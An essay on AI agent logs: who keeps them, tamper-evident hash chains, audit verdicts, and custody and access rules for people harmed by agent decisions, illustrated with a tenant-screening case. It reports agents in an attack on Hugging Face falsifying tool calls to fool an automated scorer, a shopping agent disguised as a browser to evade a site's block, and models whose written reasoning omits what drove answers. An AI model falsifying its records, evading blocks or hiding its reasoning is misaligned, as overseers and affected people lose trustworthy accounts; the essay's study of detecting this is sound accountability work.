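### What employers can see

Employees usually have less privacy than consumers because the employer owns the account. A company that uses Microsoft's Copilot can see who used it, when, and which files it opened. Staff with the right permissions can also retrieve the prompts and answers during an investigation. OpenAI lets its enterprise customers export their employees' conversations. Companies may need these tools to investigate a leak, and the law requires financial firms to keep many business communications.

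Some employers already use this kind of data to evaluate staff. In April 2025 Shopify's chief executive, Tobi Lütke, told employees that the company would add questions about AI use to its performance reviews. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that the consulting firm Accenture was counting some senior employees' weekly log-ins to its AI tools, and that regular use would affect promotions. These employers were measuring how much people used AI. There is much less evidence of managers grading staff on what they typed. The survey by Chappidi and colleagues suggests that employers also use records of algorithmic systems in general to monitor staff.

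An employer could learn more from an agent log than from a count of log-ins. Miller's landlord could rank his lettings managers by approval time. If he wanted careful checks, he would question the manager who took four seconds. If he wanted to fill flats quickly, he might hold her up as an example to the manager who took three minutes. The law might require the approval field in order to protect applicants, but the landlord would decide which behaviour to reward.

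### What happened when truck drivers' logs went electronic

American trucking offers the closest thing to a natural test of mandatory logging. Federal rules limit most truck drivers to 11 hours of driving within a 14-hour period, after which they must take ten hours off. For decades drivers recorded their hours on paper, and falsified them so often that some called the logbooks "comic books". Since December 2017 most have had to use an *electronic logging device*, which connects to the engine and automatically records when the truck is moving. Full enforcement began in April 2018. The regulator expected the devices to save about 26 lives a year by keeping tired drivers off the road.

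Drivers did comply more. According to the regulator, the share of roadside inspections that found at least one violation of the hours rules fell from 1.31% in May 2017 to 0.64% a year later. But the rules were meant to prevent crashes. In *Unintended responses to IT-enabled monitoring*, Alex Scott, Andrew Balthrop and Jason Miller (2021) tested whether the devices did that. Most of the largest trucking companies had installed such devices years earlier, so the mandate changed little for them, and the researchers could compare them with small companies and drivers who owned their own trucks.

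The study found that small operators kept to the hours rules better after the mandate, but inspectors cited them more often for unsafe driving, particularly speeding, and their crashes did not fall. An earlier version of the study estimated that crashes rose by 11.6% among drivers with a single truck and by 9% among companies with two to 20. Freight demand was unusually high in 2018, which might account for some of this if small operators responded to it differently from large ones. It is therefore safer to conclude that crashes did not fall than that they rose.

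The likely explanation is that drivers go faster to stay within the limit on hours. The device checks their hours but was not meant to check their speed. Suppose a driver has 600 miles to cover and a warehouse keeps him waiting for four hours. With a paper log, he could leave out the wait, drive for 11 hours and average about 55 miles an hour. With the device, he has ten hours left, so he has to average 60, even if he takes no breaks.

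For *Data Driven* (2022), the sociologist Karen Levy interviewed truck drivers and visited truck stops and trade shows. She writes that many companies bought the legally required log as part of a larger system that also tracked fuel use, speed, hard braking and location. Managers compared drivers on scorecards and paid bonuses to those who did well. A few made the bonus cheques out to drivers' wives so that their families would add to the pressure. Drivers who wanted to stop could once say they were out of hours, but now dispatchers could see how many hours they had left. Levy argues that drivers are tired largely because companies pay them by the mile and pay little or nothing for time spent waiting, which a more accurate log doesn't change.

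Congress foresaw some of these dangers and allowed officials to use the data only to enforce safety rules, but it set no equivalent limit on employers. In 2011 a federal appeals court threw out an earlier version of the mandate because the regulator had not dealt with the risk that companies would use the devices to harass drivers. The current rule forbids companies to use the data to push drivers into breaking the hours limits or driving while ill or exhausted. Drivers can also obtain their own records, and a company needs the driver's confirmation to change an entry. Drivers are therefore better protected than Miller, but companies can still rank them by speed and fuel use.

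Screening software could produce the same pattern. If a law required at least 60 seconds for every human approval, the lettings manager could open an application, answer her email for a minute and click "approve". The log would show that she had complied, but nobody would have compared the dates of birth.

### Whether a shopping agent must declare itself

A log usually stays with the company that runs the agent, but an agent shows its identifier to every website it visits. Supporters want identifiers to trace harm. Websites can also use them to decide which agents to block, and Amazon and Perplexity, an AI search company, are in court over whether a website can do that.

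Perplexity's Comet browser has an assistant that can log in to a customer's Amazon account and buy things. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under federal and Californian laws against unauthorised computer access. Amazon alleged that Comet disguised its agent as an ordinary Chrome browser, and that Perplexity released an update to get around Amazon's block within a day.

Amazon argues that software acting for customers should identify itself and respect a shop's decision on whether to deal with it, just as a food delivery app needs a restaurant's cooperation. It says hidden agents make it harder to protect accounts and correct mistaken orders. Perplexity replies that the agent belongs to the customer and should have the same permissions she has, and that a shop has no right to ask what tools she uses. It also accuses Amazon of wanting people to do their own shopping because agents ignore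 advertisements.

In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney made a preliminary ruling for Amazon. She found strong evidence that Perplexity's Comet entered customers' accounts with their permission but without Amazon's, and ordered Perplexity to stop. About a week later a federal appeals court put her order on hold.

Both companies have a commercial interest in the answer. Amazon runs its own shopping assistant and in 2025 began testing an agent that buys from other companies' websites. If Amazon can refuse rival agents, customers may end up with an assistant that serves the shop's interests. Miller would have a similar problem if housing websites turned away her flat-hunting agent while landlords used their own agents to screen her.

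Yet Perplexity's position would leave a website unable to tell whether a person or a program was using an account, which matters a great deal when the program goes wrong. Hugging Face, for example, could not tell at first whose agents had attacked it. An agent could identify itself as an agent and name the company running it without revealing anything more about its user. The best rule would probably require this disclosure from any agent that buys, sends or changes things. It would also stop dominant websites from refusing an agent simply because it belongs to a competitor, since otherwise the disclosure would mainly help the websites.

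### When to delete a log and when to keep it

Deleting logs quickly protects wrongdoers as well as their victims, and any company could describe it as respect for its employees' privacy. For years Google let employees set their internal chats to disappear after 24 hours, and it still left the choice to them after lawsuits had begun. In 2023 James Donato, the judge in an antitrust case brought by the games company Epic, found that Google had failed to preserve evidence. He let the jury assume that the missing messages would have hurt Google, and the jury found against the company.

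Character.AI's records raise the same difficulty. Children's chats with its characters may be the most harmful data the company could sell in a bankruptcy, but they are also the best evidence for families who say the chatbots pushed a child towards suicide. Keeping the chats out of the sale would protect the children's privacy, but erasing them would also protect the company from the lawsuits. A court would do better to have someone independent hold them until the lawsuits and investigations are over.

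Which concern should prevail depends mainly on who bears the consequences of the agent's actions. When Miller's own agent compares flats and drafts emails, the consequences fall almost entirely on her. She should be able to keep the log as long as she likes or have none, and the company behind the agent needs a strong reason to override that choice.

The screening company can't make the same argument about its agent. It would be deleting the log in the name of Miller's privacy when she is the person most likely to need it. A log of a decision about somebody else should last at least until that person has had a fair chance to challenge it. The company could still delete Miller's hospital bills once the decision was final, as long as it kept the two dates of birth.

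The harder cases involve private people whose agents hurt others. If a man uses an agent to send hundreds of threatening messages, his victim already has the messages and needs to find out who sent them. A record that links each message to an account would be enough to trace him. The company would not have to store every email that his agent or its other customers' agents had read.

A fixed time limit suits neither kind of log. If logs are deleted after thirty days, someone who wants a conversation gone today has to wait, and the log Miller needs is gone if she complains in the sixth week. For decisions about other people, the law could start the time limit when the company tells the person affected about the decision and the agent's part in it, and stop all deletion if that person complains. A company that wanted to delete its logs quickly would then have a reason to notify people quickly.

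## Whether outsiders can trust an agent log

Suppose the law stops the screening company from deleting Joan Miller's log, and the company sends her a copy when she complains. The original entry for the court search had no date of birth, but somebody added hers last week. The search therefore looks careful, and the mistake seems to lie with the court-records company. Miller can't know that the entry was changed, because an ordinary log is just a file that the company's staff can edit.

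A *tamper-evident log* lets outsiders detect later changes to its entries. It doesn't prevent those changes, and they go unnoticed unless somebody checks the log.

### How a hash chain works

A *hash* is a short code that a computer calculates from a piece of data. The widely used SHA-256 method produces a 64-character code whether the data is one word or a whole film. The same data always produces the same hash, but changing a single comma produces a completely different one. Nobody has publicly shown how to find two different pieces of data with the same SHA-256 hash, so the hash can be used to identify the data.

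In a *hash chain*, each entry contains the hash of the entry before it. Three entries from Miller's log might look like this, with invented hashes shortened to four characters.

| Entry | Contents | Hash of the previous entry | Hash of this entry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Court search for "Joan Miller", state | None | 7c1e |
| 2 | Credit check, score 671 | 7c1e | b94d |
| 3 | Lettings manager approved after four seconds | b94d | 20fa |

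If an employee adds a date of birth to entry 1, its hash changes to, say, e3a8. Entry 2 still contains the old hash, 7c1e, so anyone who recalculates entry 1's hash will see that the two don't match.

Entry 3 is easier to change, because no later entry contains its hash. The employee could change four seconds to four minutes without breaking a link. Bindschaedler and colleagues found this weakness when they edited and deleted entries at ten positions in a test log. Checking the chain alone revealed the changes at nine positions but not at the last entry.

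An employee who controls the software can also repair the chain after changing entry 1. She puts the new hash, e3a8, into entry 2, recalculates that entry's hash, puts the result into entry 3, and so on to the end of the log. The new chain is consistent but contains a false date of birth. A digital signature doesn't prevent this if the company holds the signing key, because the company can sign the new version too.

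To prevent this, someone outside the company has to keep a *checkpoint*, a copy of the latest hash. If an outsider received 20fa at 9.15 that morning, the company can't alter any of the three entries without producing a different hash. The outsider learns nothing about Miller's hospital bills, because the checkpoint contains only the hash. Without a checkpoint, the company could also show one version of the log to the regulator and another to Miller, and each would pass inspection on its own. Bindschaedler and colleagues created such double logs at ten positions and detected all of them by comparing the second version with an outside checkpoint.

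How much a chain can protect also depends on when the dishonesty starts. *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) describes a method that takes little computation and protects the entries a machine wrote before an attacker captured it. The attacker cannot read those entries or change them without detection, but the method does not protect anything the machine writes afterwards. This suits a company that fears intruders, but Miller is worried about the company itself, which has controlled the machine all along.

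Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, assumed that nobody should trust the party that keeps the log, even at the start. In their design, the keeper must publish a signed checkpoint after every new entry. Outside auditors repeatedly ask the keeper to prove that old entries are still there and that each checkpoint agrees with earlier ones. The design works only if at least one auditor is honest. If the keeper knows that nobody will check an entry, it can change that entry without being caught.

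With a simple chain, the auditor has to check every entry between two checkpoints. Crosby and Wallach made this much faster by adapting an older structure, the *Merkle tree*, for logs. The software hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the resulting codes in pairs, and so on until a single code represents the whole log. To prove that an entry is in the log, the company supplies the entry and one code from each level of the tree. In a log with 80 million entries, the proof took up 3 kilobytes, whereas a simple chain might have needed 800 megabytes.

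If the screening company recorded five entries for each of its 50,000 applications, Miller could check one of her entries with just 18 codes, without seeing anyone else's application. Crosby and Wallach's design also lets a company delete old entries on agreed terms and prove that it deleted nothing else. The screening company could therefore prove that it had erased only Miller's hospital bills, if it had stored them in a separate entry.

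### What a perfect chain cannot show

A chain protects only the entries the software writes. Suppose the agent had run a second court search with Miller's date of birth, found no evictions, and ignored the result. If the software never recorded that search, the chain would still pass every check. It would also pass if the software had written "four minutes" in the approval entry from the start.

The chain shows that nobody altered the entries after the software wrote them (*integrity*), but not that the software recorded every relevant event (*completeness*). Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their goals, because an action that bypasses their recorder leaves no trace in it. They suggest running the recorder on special hardware that can prove to outsiders which program it ran. This would make the recorder harder to bypass, but they have not built such a system.

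Zhao uses this distinction to set rules for testing what companies say about their agents. A claim must name the policy and its version, the actions and dates it covers, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and how the auditor will judge it. The claim "Our agent is safe" includes none of these details, so it fails the test whatever the logs contain.

An auditor can reach one of three verdicts on a claim that every action followed a policy. The claim is *contradicted* if the records prove a single violation. It is *supported* only if the records demonstrably captured every action and every action complied. Otherwise it is *undecidable*, and the auditor must name the missing record.

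In Zhao's example, a firm says a person approves every email its agent sends to outsiders. The testable version of this claim is that before the agent sent any outsider an email with an attachment in March, a signed-in person had granted a permission naming the recipient and the attachment. The auditor has logs from the agent, the server that issues permissions, and the gateway that delivers the firm's mail.

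| Email | What the logs show | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | All three agree on the recipient and attachment, and a person gave permission beforehand | Complied |
| 2 | Somebody clicked "confirm" in the agent's chat window, but the complete permission log contains no permission | Violated the policy |
| 3 | The agent's log names no permission, and the firm has lost the permission log for that hour | Undecidable |
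| 4 | The gateway delivered it, but the agent's log doesn't mention it, although the log passes its integrity check | Undecidable, because a person may have used the same account |

The second email alone contradicts the firm's claim about the whole of March. Without it, nobody could judge the claim until every delivery had been matched to a permission. Zhao invented these records for teaching, so they show how the rules work but not how often real companies break their promises.

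Zhao also proves that an agent's own log can never support such a claim. Imagine two firms with identical agent logs, each listing two properly approved emails. At one firm, the agent sent only those two. At the other, it also sent a third without approval and left it out of the log. An auditor who reads only the agent's log has to give both firms the same verdict, and "supported" would be wrong for one of them. Signatures, hash chains and checkpoints of that log make no difference, because they would be equally valid at both firms. (The proof assumes that the audited party may omit actions but never invents any.)

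Under these rules, Miller can refute the landlord's promise of human approval by proving one exception, while the landlord needs evidence about every rejection to support it. This seems to favour people with a complaint, but Miller can't prove that an approval is missing unless the approval log is complete, and the screening company writes that log. If the log has gaps, the verdict is undecidable, and in most lawsuits the person who brought the claim then loses. Zhao asks who should bear the uncertainty when a record lacks the needed evidence, but leaves the question for readers to discuss.

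### Twenty-eight false records

Zhao cites *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which tested the difference between integrity and completeness. The researchers had a coding agent's scaffolding keep 28 false records of its own runs. Half left out something that had happened, and the other half included something that hadn't. The scaffolding protected each record with a hash chain, and all 28 chains passed their checks. The researchers also kept a separate log outside the scaffolding, and comparing the records with that log revealed the falsehood in all 28 cases.

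The researchers knew in advance what was false, so they ran harder tests. In one, they set the rules for comparing the logs before the agents ran, and used a model from a different company. The comparison caught 64 of 66 altered records and flagged none of the 84 unaltered ones. In another set of records, which came in five formats, it caught 109 of 115. All the tasks were coding jobs of seven minutes at most, so a log of several days' work might be harder to check.

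Some records were misleading even though nobody had tampered with them. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, accepts one tool call at a time. When the model makes several at once, SWE-agent rejects the reply and records neither the reply nor the rejection. In 19 of 28 runs, its record lacked tool calls that the model had made and gave no sign that anything was missing. The entries it did contain were accurate.

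Dai and colleagues found that readers often miss such problems. They gave volunteers 115 original records and 115 copies with one careful alteration each. Three people read each record, and by majority vote they flagged 37% of the altered copies and 10% of the originals. One AI model flagged 49% of the altered copies and 5% of the originals. Another flagged 85% of the altered copies but also 42% of the originals. The volunteers were acquaintances of the researchers, so professional investigators might do better.

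The AI models were much better at working out what had gone wrong in a run, succeeding in 74% to 91% of cases. A lawyer could likewise fully understand Miller's log and still not know whether to believe it.

Dai and colleagues also examined 16 frameworks for building agents and found none that keeps a record outsiders can check without trusting the agent's software. Thirteen had no comparable record, and three had a log that the software wrote about itself. An AI model made these judgements from the source code, and a second model agreed on 15 of the 16.

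Agents may also tamper with their own records. Wijk and colleagues found falsified tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts they examined from the attack on Hugging Face. These were small, obvious tests by agents trying to fool an automated scorer, but the investigators could not rule out subtler cases. Most of the transcripts were also missing a little of the agent's activity.

To find out how much was missing, the investigators picked 100 random messages from the agents' message board and looked for the action that had posted each one. They concluded that they had slightly more than 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Zhao recommends this kind of comparison between two records, but OpenAI supplied both, so it was a better check on the agents than on the company.

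### What better records cost

Protecting a log can take so little time, storage and money that these are weak reasons not to do it. The recorder that Bindschaedler and colleagues built adds about 48 millionths of a second to each event and stores it in 512 bytes. After every 100 events, they publish a checkpoint on a public blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party controls. They estimate that this costs $2.30 per 100,000 events on a cheap secondary network, compared with $6,885 on the main Ethereum network. The two sides of a dispute may not need a blockchain if they have already agreed on someone neutral to hold the checkpoints.

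At that price, the screening company could protect its 250,000 entries for less than $6 a year. But if the entries were spread evenly over the year, 100 of them would take about three and a half hours to build up, and the company could alter them undetected until it published the next checkpoint. More frequent checkpoints would shorten that period but cost a little more.

Nian and colleagues tested a program that inspects every tool call before the agent carries it out, then writes a signed and chained record. It added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, while the model typically takes one to 30 seconds to respond. The program blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set and wrongly stopped 1.2% of 500 harmless calls.

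Good logging also needs secure software, because an attacker who takes over an agent may be able to corrupt its logs. Nian and colleagues report 617 security findings in six well-known open-source agent projects, 269 of them critical. Most involved tools that accepted whatever input the model gave them. These findings are evidence of weak security rather than bad logs. The researchers obtained both sets of results with tools they had developed.

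They also tested a way to recover some information when the log is gone. The method hides a statistical pattern in each agent's writing, which can later show who wrote what. In tests with four to six agents, it attributed 82% to 87% of the text to the right agent, but only 22% to 24% in a harsher test without identity labels. It can't show whether anyone approved an action, so it would not help Miller much.

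### Whether the written reasoning explains the action

The agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to falsify their actions but did little to hide their written reasoning, in which they often stated their plans openly. Such text can be valuable evidence, but it may not reveal what made the agent act. A hash chain can only prove that nobody changed the text later.

Researchers have tested whether a model's written reasoning is faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model reached its answer, by slipping a hint into a question. Models often give the answer the hint suggests without mentioning it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which models trained to reason acknowledged relying on such hints less than 20% of the time. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) notes that reasoning tends to be more faithful when the model needs it to complete the task,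 but also cites evidence that models sometimes keep writing out their reasoning long after they have settled on an answer.

*Computation, Not Memory* (2026) suggests that an agent's written reasoning can affect what it does. In the experiment, two small models were given a task in which a file was locked, along with reasoning written for a version in which it was unlocked. One model moved the locked file in 43 of 114 cases and the other in 41 of 104. The paper concludes that the action appears to follow the conclusions and plan in the reasoning.

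Even then, an agent's conclusion may not follow from its reasoning. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) found that agents carry out the decisions they state but often fail to draw the right conclusion from their own reasoning. An agent might note that the two Joan Millers were born 27 years apart and still attribute the eviction to the wrong one. A log of that reasoning would show where the agent went wrong.

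According to the reasoning in Miller's log, her application was rejected because of the eviction. This is probably accurate, since under the landlord's rule the eviction led directly to rejection. If she suspected discrimination, the reasoning would be much weaker evidence, because an agent influenced by her surname or neighbourhood might not mention either. A company could then present the agent's innocent-looking reasoning as proof of fairness.

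A better test would be to run the agent again with a different surname and see whether the result changes. The investigator would need the same version of the model and the same instructions, and would have to repeat the test several times because models don't always give the same answer twice. Miller has neither the model nor the instructions, while the screening company and the AI company could run the test whenever they liked.

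### Independent of whom

These designs all depend on an independent party, but they differ in whom that party must be independent of. In Zhao's example, the permission server and the mail gateway belong to the same firm as the agent, but different teams run them. This is enough for the firm's own auditor, who mainly suspects the agent and the people in charge of it. Dai and colleagues suspect the agent's scaffolding and assume that whoever runs the outside log is honest. Miller suspects the screening company, which would normally run both the scaffolding and the outside log.

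Dai and colleagues recognise this problem and found one record that the company running the agent could not alter, which was the model developer's own copy of every exchange with the model. They retrieved all 708 copies from one set of runs, and each was identical to the outside log. In Miller's case, the developer's copy would show a court search without a date of birth, if somebody obtained it before the developer deleted it.

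The service that an agent uses could also act as a witness. Figuera (2026) proposes in *Notarized Agents* that each service sign a receipt for every request it gets from an agent and publish the receipt in a public log. The court-records company's receipt would contain a hash of the search terms. If the screening company later added a date of birth to the search terms in its own log, they would no longer match the hash in the receipt. Creating a receipt takes about half a millisecond.

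But the service encrypts the receipt so that only the agent's owner can read it, and Miller is not the owner. Figuera designed the system for owners who don't trust the company running their agent. The record can also be incomplete, because an agent that avoids a service leaves no receipt there, and the public log could return only ten of twenty receipts. Figuera puts adoption in 2026 at zero because services have no reason to issue receipts.

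A hash chain that the screening company controls alone could even make things worse for Miller. The company could truthfully tell a court that its log passes every cryptographic check, and a judge might trust the log too much, as English courts did with Horizon. Miller needs a checkpoint that an outsider has held since before the dispute to show that someone altered an entry, and a record written by someone other than the company to show that an entry is missing or was false from the start.

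The court-records company and the AI company may each have such a record of the court search. There may be none of the four-second approval, because only the landlord and the screening company took part in it, and both would look better if the log showed four minutes instead of four seconds.

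## Which rules on custody and access shift power to affected people

An outside copy of the log helps Joan Miller only if whoever holds it is required to let her, or someone acting for her, use it. A law on agent logs must therefore settle who holds the log, who may open it, what they may use it for, and what must happen if they find a mistake. Lawmakers have already answered these questions for stockbrokers, pilots and drivers, in ways that favour different people.

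### Leaving the log with the company

The cheapest arrangement leaves the log with the screening company and lets a regulator inspect it, as the AI Act will. A similar, long-standing rule requires American stockbrokers to keep their business messages for years and produce them when the Securities and Exchange Commission asks. A broker that stored them electronically used to have to name an outside firm that could hand them over if the broker would not, but in 2022 the commission agreed to accept a promise from one of the broker's executives instead. Staff at many large banks evaded the rule by discussing business on WhatsApp, and since 2021 American regulators have fined their employers more than $2 billion.

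Fines of that size give a company a strong reason to keep its records. But the rule gives a broker's customer no right to read the messages about her account. She depends on a regulator choosing to look at her case, as Miller would. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, an international statement on AI safety research (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026), has a similar gap. It describes responsibility as spread across developers, deployers, cloud companies and open-source projects. It names ten principles for managing the risks of agents, including auditability and traceable identity, but none of them, as named, is about access or redress for the people agents act on.

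### What pilots got in return for the cockpit recorder

An airliner's cockpit voice recorder stores the crew's conversation. After a crash in the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board takes custody of the recorder, so the airline doesn't keep evidence that may implicate it. The board is an independent agency that looks for causes and recommends improvements but can't punish anyone.

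Pilots tolerate the recorder partly because the law limits what anyone can do with it. *49 USC 1114* forbids the Board to publish the recording but requires it to publish the parts of the transcript it considers relevant. If someone suing over the crash wants the rest, another section of *Title 49* requires a judge to review the recording in private first. The judge may release it only if the person suing could not otherwise get a fair trial, and must then restrict it to people who need it for the case and seal it if it becomes evidence. The aviation regulator does not use these recordings to fine pilots or suspend their licences. Even so, pilots' unions have fought proposals to add video.

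Bereaved families get a credible account of what happened, but the same law keeps the Board's accident reports out of lawsuits for damages. The Board's regulations let families use the investigators' factual reports, which contain no conclusions about the cause. The airline and the manufacturer can lend engineers to the investigation. The Board needs their expertise, but the arrangement gives the companies an early view of the evidence and a chance to influence how the investigators interpret it.

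An investigator like this would suit an event as serious as the attack on Hugging Face, but it would never open a case about one flat. Copying every aviation rule would also bar Miller from using the findings to win compensation, which may be her only remaining remedy. The limits on how records can be used are more useful. A law could let Miller see that the lettings manager took four seconds, and let the screening company use that fact to improve its checks, while forbidding the landlord to rank his staff by approval time. The manager would then have less reason to fake a careful review.

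### Who owns the data from a car crash

Most new cars contain an event data recorder, which stores figures such as speed and braking around the moment of a crash. The Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation's *Driver Privacy Act of 2015* (2015) explains a bill, passed by Congress later that year, that made this data the property of the car's owner or lessee. Anyone else needs the owner's consent or a court's authorisation to access it, unless the purpose is a federal safety investigation, emergency medical help, or research that doesn't identify the owner. Mondaq's *Driver Privacy Act of 2015 Addresses Privacy Concerns for Data Collected* notes that the data can be extremely valuable in deciding who was at fault.

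The law protects drivers from insurers and carmakers who want the data. But suppose the car hits a pedestrian, and the recorder's data could prove that the driver never braked. The data belongs to the driver, so the pedestrian has no right to it, and the driver has good reason to refuse consent. Maine's law makes access somewhat easier by making an exception for routine requests for evidence in a civil or criminal case, but the pedestrian still has to sue first. If agent logs followed the same principle, Miller's log would belong to the landlord or the screening company, and she would be in the pedestrian's position.

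Germany gives outsiders a stronger right to data from cars that can partly drive themselves. These cars must record when the driver was in control and when the software was. Under the Road Traffic Act, the car's keeper must arrange for a third party to receive this data if they need it to bring or defend a legal claim over an accident involving the car. The data is normally kept for six months, or for three years if the car was in an accident. Hoeren, in *§ 63a StVG und die Datenverarbeitung bei Kraftfahrzeugen*, notes that the third party must meet all the conditions and that strict limits on the purposes for which the data is used should apply to them as well.

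This rule would fit Miller's case well, because her right to the log would come from what the agent did to her. But the evidence may stay in a car that the keeper can sell or scrap. The German motoring club ADAC therefore wants cars to send a copy to an independent data trustee, which would also make tampering harder.

American car recorders also show a risk of voluntary logging. No federal rule requires a carmaker to install one, though safety campaigners estimate that over 99% of new vehicles have them. In 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) required any recorder to store 20 seconds of data before a crash at ten readings a second, up from five seconds at two readings a second. This would give investigators about 200 readings of a car's speed instead of ten. The agency estimated that upgrading each recorder would cost between $0.87 and $2.20. Carmakers replied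 that they could not redesign every model in time and might have to switch some recorders off. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026) gave most carmakers until September 2031 to comply fully, partly to avoid losing the data altogether. A law that sets standards only for companies that choose to keep agent logs would give those companies the same bargaining power, because they could stop keeping logs.

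### A receipt for everyone the agent turns down

A rule could require the screening company to send Miller part of the log with the rejection, even if she doesn't ask. Her receipt might read: "We found a 2024 eviction of Joan R. Miller, born 1961. The landlord declines anyone with an eviction in the past five years. If this is not you, reply by Friday." It could also include a hash of the full log, which would give her a checkpoint of her own.

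When police in England and Wales stop and search somebody, they must record their grounds for the search, and the person is entitled to a copy. That person knows what happened and can dispute an entry.

The serious objection to receipts is that they leave the job of catching mistakes to the people least able to do it. Someone who has applied for twenty flats, works two jobs and reads English with difficulty may delete the email. She may also worry that landlords will see her as a troublemaker if she complains. The company could then argue that she had her chance to object and accepted the result, much as websites treat clicking past a privacy notice as consent. A receipt could even leave her worse off if a regulator stopped looking for mistakes because it assumed applicants would report them.

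Part of the answer is to make the company do more of the work. The law could establish that silence never counts as agreement, and could require the company to check the match again before it sends any rejection based on a court record. Applicants could also name a tenants' union when they apply, and the company would have to send the union a copy of every receipt. Someone with many records can find problems that a person with only one cannot. In 2013, for example, the police inspectorate read 8,783 police search records from England and Wales and found that 27% did not contain sufficient grounds for the search. Sending receipts to an intermediary helps only where one exists and has the money to read them.

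### Giving the log to someone outside the company

*Policing Body Cameras* (Schumm, 2017), a report for the US National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers, proposes the most detailed scheme for independent custody. Police forces would hand control of their footage to a civilian board, whose staff would store the recordings, handle requests and make redactions. Prosecutors and defendants would get access at the same time. Anyone else would normally receive a version with blurred faces and no sound. A person in a recording could have it kept for longer without filing a complaint, and officers would need a warrant to search old footage for other offences.

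The association's board adopted the report over some members' dissent, and its proposal remains untested. Schumm suggests the federal government could pay a few places to try it. The technology is less of an obstacle, since one camera manufacturer already offered storage that neither police officers nor its own technicians could open.

Independence depends heavily on who appoints the board. In Schumm's example, the mayor, the city council and the police would choose three of its five members, leaving one seat for defence lawyers and one for community groups. A city that wanted to protect its police force could probably outvote the other two members. A custodian for agent logs would face similar pressure if screening companies chose and paid it, because it would lose business by helping applicants. Funding the custodian through a compulsory levy on the companies, and letting tenants' groups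 choose at least half of its board, would reduce that risk.

A custodian also can't release what nobody recorded. Schumm describes a monitor in New Orleans who reviewed 145 reports of police using force and found documentation of footage for only 49. Officers may be tempted to leave their cameras off. An AI agent's software could avoid that problem by sending entries to the custodian automatically, but the company would still decide what the software records. Equal access also favours the side with more staff. Schumm warns that public defenders may not have the time or experts to examine the footage they receive.

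### Representatives who hold the key

A data trust would let people's chosen representatives decide who uses the log. Many American airlines already use a similar arrangement on a small scale. They analyse data from ordinary flights to find dangerous habits, such as approaching the runway too fast. The analysts usually see no names. Only a "gatekeeper", normally from the pilots' union, can link a flight to its crew and talk to them about it. This lets the airline track safety trends while making it harder for managers to use the data against a particular pilot.

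The arrangement works because the airline needs the pilots' cooperation and the pilots have a union to represent them year after year. Rejected tenants have neither advantage, since they deal with a landlord once, don't know one another, and soon move on. A tenants' trust would therefore need a legal right to the logs and secure funding.

Whom the representative represents also matters. A union for lettings staff might reasonably object to releasing the log entry for the four-second approval, because a member could lose her job over it. Miller needs that entry, so she would need her own representatives.

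### Limiting each search and recording who looked

Not every reader needs the whole log, no matter who holds it. Chan and colleagues suggest hiding names and also limiting how many records a reader can open, for instance to those that match an approved search.

In the tenants' case, an approved search could count the rejections that relied on a court record whose date of birth didn't match the applicant's. The tenants' body would see the count and some entries with names removed, and nobody there would need to read about Miller's hospital bills. If the results showed a defect, an independent adjudicator could order the custodian to write to the applicants.

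Germany's vehicle register records every automated lookup, including the search terms, the data retrieved, the date and time, and the office that made the request. For lookups in the central register, officials must also record the reason and enough information to identify the person responsible. The authorities may use these entries mainly to check data protection and security, with an exception for serious crimes against people, and must delete them after six months. For agent logs, it would be better to show such entries to the people concerned, as Estonia's tracker does, because Miller is more likely than an inspector to notice that a landlord she has never contacted opened her file.

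German officials can also search the register only for a particular vehicle or keeper. Applied to agent logs, that rule would protect privacy but would also stop a tenants' body from finding everyone with the same false match. The law should instead allow searches for the agent's errors but not searches for people. For example, it would allow a search for mismatched birth dates but not one for applicants with unpaid medical bills. Somebody has to approve each search, because a search for errors can also be a way to search for people.

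Here is how the main designs compare when applied to tenant screening. The ratings are judgements rather than measurements.

| Design | Cost | Privacy risk | Chance of capture | How it fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Company keeps the log, regulator can inspect it | Low | Moderate, because the company can reuse the data | High | The regulator never asks |
| Receipt for each applicant | Low | Low to moderate, because later landlords may demand to see receipts | Low | People don't read it or can't act on it |
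| Independent custodian | High | High if many companies' logs sit in one place | Moderate, depending on who appoints and pays | The record was incomplete when it arrived |
| Data trust or representative | Moderate to high | Moderate | Moderate, especially if companies fund it | It represents the wrong people or runs out of money |
| Tiered access with a log of every viewing | Moderate | Lowest for full logs | Depends on who approves searches | The approver refuses useful searches, or nobody checks who looked |

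These designs can work together. A custodian could hold the full log, applicants could get receipts, and a tenants' body could run approved searches.

### What happens to 300 wrongly refused applicants

A rough calculation with invented figures shows how much the choice could matter. Suppose a screening company less careful than Miller's assesses 10,000 applicants in a year and turns down 3,000, of whom 300 should have passed. A remedy means a new decision or compensation.

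With request-only access, applicants can get the log if they ask, but nobody tells them it exists. Automatic receipts give every rejected applicant the facts that led to the rejection. The shares at each step from notice to remedy under these two rules are as follows.

| Step | Request-only access | Automatic receipts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrongly refused | 300 | 300 |
| Learn that there is a record | 60 (20%) | 300 (100%) |
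| Ask for it | 15 (25%) | 300 (no request needed) |
| Receive it in time | 9 (60%) | 300 (100%) |
| Find the mistake | 6 (67%) | 120 (40%) |
| Obtain a remedy | 3 (50%) | 30 (25%) |

Receipts produce ten times as many remedies, even though the last two percentages are lower. The few people who ask for a log are probably unusually determined, while receipts also reach people with little time or confidence.

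Suppose a tenants' body can also search all the logs. It finds 240 of the 300 mistakes, takes them to a tribunal as a single case, and wins a remedy for 75% of those applicants, or 180 people, including any who would have succeeded alone. A tenth of the 60 applicants the search misses still succeed with their receipts, which adds six. The total is 186, or 62% of everyone wrongly refused.

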